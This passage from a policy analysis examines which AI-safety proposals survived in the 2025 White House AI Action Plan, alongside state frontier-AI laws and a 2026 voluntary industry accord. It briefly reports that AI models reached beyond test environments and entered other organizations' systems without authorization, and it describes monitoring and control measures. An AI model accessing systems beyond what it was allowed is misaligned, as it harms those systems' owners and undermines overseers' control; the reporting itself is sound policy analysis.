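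These measures would help once an agency knew about a problem. But the only new requirement is on government officials, so a developer whose model caused a serious incident would not have to tell anyone.

In the plan's introduction, the White House writes that the country must prevent advanced technology from being stolen or misused, and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Unlike METR's proposal, this sentence doesn't commit anyone to preparing new rules. None of the plan's 103 bullets assigns the general task of watching for unforeseen risks, though CAISI's evaluations would cover part of it.

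The procurement bullet comes much closer to a mandate. It would have the government contract only with frontier developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted a condition on the models of companies that sell to the government, so its proposal counts as redirected. Anthropic's proposed incentives for better security are less similar to the bullet, because they concerned how companies protect their systems.

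In *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, a Brookings Institution collection of commentaries, Friedler (2025) called the bias condition "remarkably heavy-handed" for a document that mostly aimed to remove regulations. The White House could have added weapons safeguards or a security condition to the same bullet.

### The administration's case against mandates

America's AI Action Plan opens its first pillar by arguing against regulation. It says that American companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" to stay ahead, and that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It quotes Vance's warning that onerous rules would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a promising technology, and says that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

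The point about established companies is a common and often valid objection to regulation, since large companies can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. It applies less to most of these proposals, which covered frontier developers. A startup building an app on someone else's model would not have had to commission a national security audit. The objection applies more to FLI's off-switch, because Van Beek wanted it in "all advanced AI systems".

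The argument about timing is stronger. Rules written in early 2025 might have fixed on the wrong tests or the wrong risks, and a moratorium would have slowed the companies the White House wanted to win. METR and Anthropic had partly answered this argument by proposing that the government gather evidence first. The White House was vague about funding this work and did not say what findings would justify a mandate later.

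The plan also calls for removing existing rules. It directs OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and the White House budget office to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. It also calls for a review of the FTC's Biden-era investigations for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the FTC's past orders could be changed or set aside for the same reason. FLI had wanted the FTC to investigate AI companies more.

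Two other passages make mandates less likely or less effective. The White House supports open-weight models because startups can use them without depending on another company, organizations can run them on sensitive data, and academics need them for experiments. It also hopes American open models will become global standards. These benefits are real, but a required off-switch would be of little use on a model that anyone can download and alter. The model's developer may also never learn of incidents involving other people's copies.

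The changes to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework matter less for mandates because the framework was already voluntary. But deleting its references to misinformation removes official mention of one of the harms that FLI's persuasion ban was meant to prevent. Nicol Turner Lee, another contributor to the Brookings collection, wrote that NIST's work on reducing bias and discrimination would be eliminated. The plan's text is narrower and requires only that NIST remove references to three subjects. Landry Signé, also of Brookings, thought the plan made too little use of regulators and paid too little attention to accountability and transparency.

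### Anthropic's call for transparency

Anthropic identified a similar gap on the day the plan came out, writing that it "would have liked to see the report do more." It wanted leading developers to meet basic standards for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities so that outsiders could check. None of the six headings in its March submission concerned public disclosure, so it had developed or emphasized this request since then.

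Anthropic argued that the standards would not slow companies down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary safety frameworks, and Anthropic had recently added stronger protections against weapons misuse when it released Claude Opus 4. This shows that a leading company can manage such measures, but some companies might not adopt them voluntarily, which is the main reason to make them compulsory.

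Anthropic preferred a single national standard and shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws. But it opposed barring states from passing laws to protect their residents if the federal government failed to act. It called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument".

### State laws and attempts to override them

That moratorium had been in a budget bill in Congress. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, three weeks before the White House published the plan. The plan therefore relies on measures that did not require action by Congress. Agencies with discretionary funding for AI are to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its legal duties.

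The White House also wrote that Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws", as long as these don't hold back innovation too much. It did not define prudent or burdensome laws, so states had to guess whether a safety law would cost them money. OpenAI's request for federal law to override state rules therefore counts as weakened.

Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. It also told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the order's effect depends on courts,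 agencies and Congress.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, the deadline FLI had proposed. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

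Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to the Center for AI Policy's main request, though the center wanted the audits to inform federal security agencies. The three laws contain nothing like FLI's proposed moratorium, off-switch or persuasion ban.

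The laws apply to companies that operate nationally, so a few states can influence how developers behave everywhere, which is also why the companies care so much about preemption. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The state laws were still going ahead at the start of December, and New York had opened registration for developers.

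### The White House Accord

The federal government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. According to Mascellino, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization.

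The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others

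The plan mentioned malicious behavior only in adversaries' models, but the accord calls for American companies to watch for it in their own models during training and after release.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

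The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board oversight was softer. Each company "will aim" to have a committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

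| Measure | Main duties | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 2026 | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Binding |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and team, outside auditor, board review | December 2026 and January 2027 | Voluntary |

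The accord's audits resemble those the Center for AI Policy wanted, but the auditors report mainly to a committee of the company's own board. The center wanted them to help security agencies judge the threat. Under the accord, a company could keep a bad report private unless a law requires disclosure. Amazon and Microsoft, which belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in 2025, have not signed the accord.

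The national security think tank CNAS (2025) had warned almost a year earlier that voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the government would probably prove insufficient as transparency became more costly. The accord will face that problem if an auditor finds a flaw that would delay a profitable model. The company's board would decide whether to accept the delay, and the accord gives no federal official the power to require it.

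## Whether reframing explains what survived

Several of the proposals that safety organizations had presented in the administration's own terms have counterparts in the plan, so it would be easy to conclude that this reframing worked. But that conclusion combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- The plan resembles the proposals. A reader can check this by comparing the texts.
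- The proposals influenced the plan. This requires evidence about how the White House wrote it, such as an early draft that changed after somebody read a comment, or a drafter's account of where an idea came from.
- The reframed wording made the proposals influential. This requires some idea of how the same officials would have treated the same request in different language.

The plan resembles many of the proposals, particularly those for government research and testing. But there is little public evidence that any particular safety proposal influenced it, and even less about whether their wording had an effect. Still, some explanations are more plausible than others, given the main drafter's accounts and which proposals survived.

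### Who claims or grants credit

Anthropic claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. Most of its examples were about infrastructure and the use of AI: faster permits for data centers and energy projects, fewer obstacles to AI in federal agencies, and wider adoption in defense. These matches are weak evidence about whether safety arguments worked. Near the end of its statement, Anthropic described the overlap as a sign of "a shared understanding", which is a more modest claim than influence because Anthropic and the government could have agreed without either persuading the other.

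Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had listed several of the plan's items among the proposals it had shared with the administration. But ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes many of the provisions as part of an emerging "bipartisan consensus" on AI policy. If that is right, it weakens any single organization's claim to credit, including ARI's, because officials could have heard the same ideas from many people. The post also compares the plan's evaluation system to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals. This overstates what the plan contains, since CAISI cannot delay a model's release the way the FDA can keep a drug off the market.

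Judging by the text alone, the Federation of American Scientists has one of the better cases for having influenced the Action Plan, which adopted its request about priorities in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan. However, the government revises the strategic plan every few years, and anyone familiar with federal research policy might have suggested using it.

The House Science Committee's January 2026 briefing paper says that the plan "incorporates the feedback" of more than 10,000 public comments. This can't be true of all of them, because most were about copyright, which the plan doesn't mention.

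The IAPP was more skeptical. It separated the plan's actions into those that matched common requests from organizations and those that seemed to come from the administration's own priorities. The common requests it found in the plan were for AI education, data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business. Many organizations had also wanted some kind of guardrail on high-risk uses of AI, but the IAPP found "only slight nods" to this in the condition about ideological bias, research into how AI systems work, and support for evaluations.

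Safety organizations could reasonably count the research and the evaluations as successes. The IAPP's reading doesn't contradict this, because the IAPP looked for the requests that organizations made most often, while Anthropic and ARI looked for their own. But the IAPP also found that the plan went further than the commenters on export controls, chip manufacturing and military use of AI. This suggests that the administration would have written a plan heavy on national security regardless of what the safety organizations submitted.

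### What the main drafter has said

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan, but Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser at OSTP, did most of the writing. Ball joined the office in mid-April 2025, about a month after the comment deadline, and announced his departure on August 11 to return to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to MeriTalk.

In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said that he "held the pen" for the vast majority of the process. This let him decide between agencies that wanted different wording. He also said that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version, and that he had done most of the research for it before he joined the White House. He advised others to arrive with fully developed ideas, because the White House is a poor place to come up with new ones.

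This timeline makes it unlikely that the comments changed Ball's mind. He had most of a draft perhaps two or three weeks after starting the job, and OSTP had received more than 10,000 responses. But OSTP had been responsible for the plan since January, so his colleagues could have taken ideas from the comments before he arrived.

Ball looked at many of the comments. He told Statecraft that many were very helpful and a few were extremely useful. His example was a set of specific, practical suggestions about power for data centers, which helped him learn the subject. He also read comments from groups representing dairy farmers and wanted a section on agriculture, but left it out because he wasn't confident enough about what the government should do. On the day of the plan's release, while still at the White House, he thanked the thousands of people who had responded and called their input "essential".

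These remarks show that at least some comments mattered and that Ball valued specific proposals, but not that anything in the plan came from a safety organization's comment. Neither account is neutral, since a departing official has reasons to be generous to the public in a thank-you note and to emphasize his own preparation in an interview.

Ball was clearer about why ideas were left out. He said the plan was meant to contain actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), he added that the White House had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the comments for brevity and focus. A proposal may therefore be absent because it needed a new law or more money, or because the drafters had no space for it, rather than because anyone disliked the argument.

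Agencies could also change a proposal after the first draft. Ball sent each agency the actions that concerned it and negotiated over them for two and a half months. They discussed technical details and whether to keep some actions, and the drafters adjusted others to fit an agency's staff and funding. The Commerce Department may have insisted that it would only "explore" location verification for chips, but there is no public evidence about who chose that verb.

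The Institute for Progress (IFP) wanted developers that built data centers on federal land to accept conditions such as cybersecurity guarantees. Ball told Statecraft that the security concern was real, but he objected to the power this method would give the government, because a landlord can write whatever it likes into a lease. IFP had already argued for its proposals on grounds of security and competitiveness, as the administration wanted, so its framing was not the obstacle.

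Ball also had doubts about the most popular reframing, which was competition with China. He told Frazier and colleagues that AI policy would eventually need a better justification, and he thought both parties used this one because they couldn't agree on anything else. He was talking about political rhetoric in general, not the comments, so his remark is only weak evidence of how he read them.

Ball also made a remark more favorable to reframing, advising people with policy ideas to look for proposals that unusual coalitions could support. A test for dangerous capabilities, for example, might appeal to safety researchers because they fear losing control of AI and to defense officials because they fear China. Describing the test's military value could win over defense officials even if it didn't persuade Ball.

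### Other explanations for the matches

OSTP's request for comments had already named most of the subjects that safety organizations raised, so the plan might well have covered them even if none of those organizations had replied. The request did not name biosecurity.

Earlier policy may explain that exception, because Trump had already ordered stronger DNA screening in May 2025. The AI Safety Institute and the controls on advanced chips also predated the plan, and a Biden-era roadmap had mentioned data center security, as Statecraft's interviewer pointed out to Ball. Inertia is often enough to explain why the government continues a policy that an organization asked it to keep. That explanation is less convincing for the institute, because the administration was reviewing Biden's AI policies and could have closed it. Comments in the institute's favor may have helped, although Lutnick announced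 what would happen to it before the plan came out.

Developers and national security experts supported many of the same ideas, as the law and policy website Just Security shows in its roundup of selected submissions. Google and two security-focused research organizations, CNAS and CSET, wanted the government to work with laboratories and intelligence agencies on evaluating threats. The Center for Data Innovation criticized the government for thinking too much about risk, but still wanted to keep a refocused AI Safety Institute because it feared that states would otherwise write conflicting rules. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as part of a single point of contact for AI companies.

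Government testing had so much support that its survival is weak evidence of which argument succeeded. But support from influential organizations was not always enough. Just Security reports that the Center for Data Innovation, CNAS and CSET all proposed national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and that CSET wanted protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies. The plan includes neither the databases nor the whistleblower protection. OpenAI and Google also failed to get the copyright protections they wanted for training AI.

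Some matches are probably coincidences. Pairing each of the 4,784 recommendations that IFP extracted with each of the plan's 102 distinct actions gives almost 488,000 pairs. If one pair in a thousand looked similar by chance, there would be about 488 coincidental matches, or nearly five for every action.

An organization that makes many requests is also more likely to find at least one in the plan by coincidence. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of a coincidental match, independent of the others. An organization with seven requests, about the average in IFP's data, would have a 52% chance of at least one match (1 − 0.9⁷). For ARI, with 26 recommendations, the chance would be 94%. The 10% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why one or two matches are poor evidence of influence.

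A match between a request and the plan is stronger evidence of influence if the request was unusual and specific. Anthropic's proposal for sharing information about threats to AI may be an example, since the plan's information-sharing center closely resembles it. But government officials could also have gotten the idea from the centers that other industries already have.

### What research on comments and policy texts adds

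Studies of other government consultations give mixed evidence about whether comments matter. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on federal regulations. Some studies found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence. A survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials found that they valued data and technical recommendations, which fits Ball's praise for specific suggestions on power.

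Other research in the review gives less reason to think that comments change rules. A study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, partly to defend a rule in court. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

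The comparison with the AI Action Plan is imperfect because agencies are legally required to consider comments on proposed regulations, whereas OSTP had made a much looser promise. Comments on the plan could therefore have had less influence. But Ball estimated that OSTP had only 25 or 30 staff when he left, and a small office writing about dozens of subjects might have welcomed usable ideas.

Tran and colleagues also studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. The study did not measure what the government did with those sources, so it suggests only that safety nonprofits might have had an advantage over developers if evidence alone had determined the result.

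Governments often fail to explain how they used public comments. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The American case was a 2024 request for comments on models with public weights, issued by a Commerce Department agency under the Biden administration. It received 326 comments, while Australia received 510 submissions and Colombia 73.

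Aaronson and Moreno asked how each government publicized its consultation, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used the responses. They concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been responsive. Colombia published its final document six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told the researchers that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and included relevant contributions.

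The study's standard for responsiveness is strict. Australia did not meet it, even though it published a report on what it had heard and created a temporary expert group in response. A government can also use a comment without documenting it, so the study is better evidence about accountability than about influence. Judged by the same standard, the White House acknowledged the comments on the AI plan but did not publicly explain which ones it had used or why it had rejected the others.

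In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) offer a way to examine the plan's own language. They scored 91 policy documents, including many sections of the plan, on five subjects. They split each document into 200-word passages, then used an AI model to convert each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for short descriptions of policy goals, such as "Cyber Defense & Resilience". They measured how similar each document's closest passage was to each description and combined the results into scores from 0 to 100.

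| Document | National security | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: interpretability, control and robustness | 52.37 | 45.59 |
| Plan: evaluating national security risks | 53.60 | 46.15 |
| Plan: biosecurity | 54.42 | 47.07 |
| Plan: protecting AI innovations | 57.99 | 46.80 |
| Plan: evaluations ecosystem | 47.15 | 48.46 |
| California SB 53 | 50.85 | 55.28 |
| New York RAISE Act | 50.28 | 53.28 |

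The researchers classified seven of the plan's sections as mainly about safety and security, and all seven scored higher on national security. The two state laws show the opposite pattern. These results support the impression that the White House discussed safety measures in the language of national security.

But the scores measure similarity of subject, not quality or effect. Carvão and colleagues warn that their method can't tell whether a passage promotes or restricts something. Their definition of safety also gives heavy weight to testing requirements, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection, so a section without mandates is likely to get a lower safety score even if its purpose is to make AI safer. Small differences in the scores deserve little attention. The paper's detailed results also appear to contain copying errors, since three different documents have identical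 scores on all six parts of the national security measure.

One would expect the plan's security language whether reframing had worked or nobody had tried it, because Trump's executive order had set dominance and national security as goals before OSTP asked for comments.

### Framing compared with the type of proposal

The type of action requested is a better guide to what survived than reframing is. Of the 21 requests on research funding and government testing compared earlier in this reference, the plan adopted 7, weakened 7, redirected 2 and left out 5. Of the 12 proposals on mandatory rules, it redirected 1 and left out the other 11.

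The table below sorts proposals by type of action and by main justification. The top row contains proposals justified mainly by security, competitiveness or another of the administration's goals, and the bottom row contains those justified mainly by the risk of people losing control of AI.

| Main justification | Government research, testing or convening | Mandates on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
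| The administration's goals | Anthropic's national security evaluations: adopted<br>ARI's tests of foreign models: adopted<br>FLI's tracking of job losses by state: weakened<br>IFP's interpretability "grand challenge": weakened<br>Anthropic's threat-sharing channels: redirected<br>Bau and colleagues' NIST working group: absent | FLI's moratorium: absent<br>Center for AI Policy's audits: absent<br>Center for AI Safety Action Fund's reporting requirements: absent<br>Anthropic's required tests if evidence shows critical risks: absent<br>ARI's weapons safeguards for contractors: redirected |
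| Loss of control | METR's cooperation with companies on security: adopted<br>METR's standards for when to test for dangerous capabilities: weakened<br>Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's research on tests for deception: absent<br>Anthropic's study of control over highly agentic models: absent | ControlAI's licensing regulator: absent<br>METR's preparation for future duties: absent |

In this sample, the plan adopted 6 of the 10 proposals for government work, at least in weakened form, and none of the 7 mandates. Framing made much less difference. In the top row, 4 of the 11 proposals survived in some form, as did 2 of the 6 in the bottom row.

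The requests are fairly easy to classify by type but harder to classify by argument. FLI's moratorium and the Center for AI Policy's audits are borderline because both organizations used the administration's terms but also worried openly about losing control of AI. Moving both requests to the bottom row would change the survival rates to 4 of 9 and 2 of 8, which looks like a modest advantage for reframing, but all the mandates would still have failed.

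FLI's submission provides a more direct comparison, because the same organization was writing to the same officials. The plan includes nothing like the moratorium FLI requested. FLI also asked for tracking of jobs lost to AI in each state, and the plan creates an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs and publish regular analyses. The plan doesn't promise figures for each state, so the request counts as weakened. FLI's adapted language did not get the moratorium into the plan, and its request may not have led to the hub, since Anthropic, as Just Security notes, had also asked the White House to monitor AI's effects on the economy.

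Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund each got some of the work they had asked the government to do, but none of the duties they had asked it to place on developers.

METR described the danger frankly, and the plan still includes the cooperation on security that METR wanted. This suggests that frankness about the danger did not rule out every request that came with it, though the White House may have acted for its own reasons.

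The rule that Ball described is part of the explanation. A moratorium or a licensing regulator would probably have needed Congress, while agencies could start research and tests under their existing powers. The rule also helps to explain why the plan left out some proposals that placed no duty on anyone but would have needed money, such as the Federation of American Scientists' fellowship program and IFP's advance commitments to buy interpretability tools.

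But the executive branch could impose some duties without a new law, such as the weapons safeguards that ARI wanted to require of federal contractors. It could also prepare for possible future duties, as METR had asked it to. The administration's dislike of regulating AI developers therefore mattered as well as the legal limits, and even ARI's strong security argument did not overcome it.

These comparisons have serious limits. The 17 proposals in the table were hand-picked from a few prominent organizations, so a test of statistical significance would be meaningless, and someone else could choose or grade the proposals differently. Commenters who wrote openly about loss of control also tended to want mandates, so few cases differ only in language. The table contains no pair of identical requests, one reframed and one not, from equally influential organizations.

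Reframing could also have had effects that a comparison of texts would miss. It may have persuaded officials to keep reading, or helped an agency defend an item during negotiations. An organization that decided to write about national security may have dropped its request for mandates at the same time, in which case the reframing changed the substance of its proposal as well as the wording. Without reframing, the White House might have included even fewer safety measures.

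The plan's drafts would be the best additional evidence. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that he combined agencies' comments by hand from many separate Word documents. If the government released those files, they could show when each safety measure entered the plan and whether an agency or the White House later weakened it.
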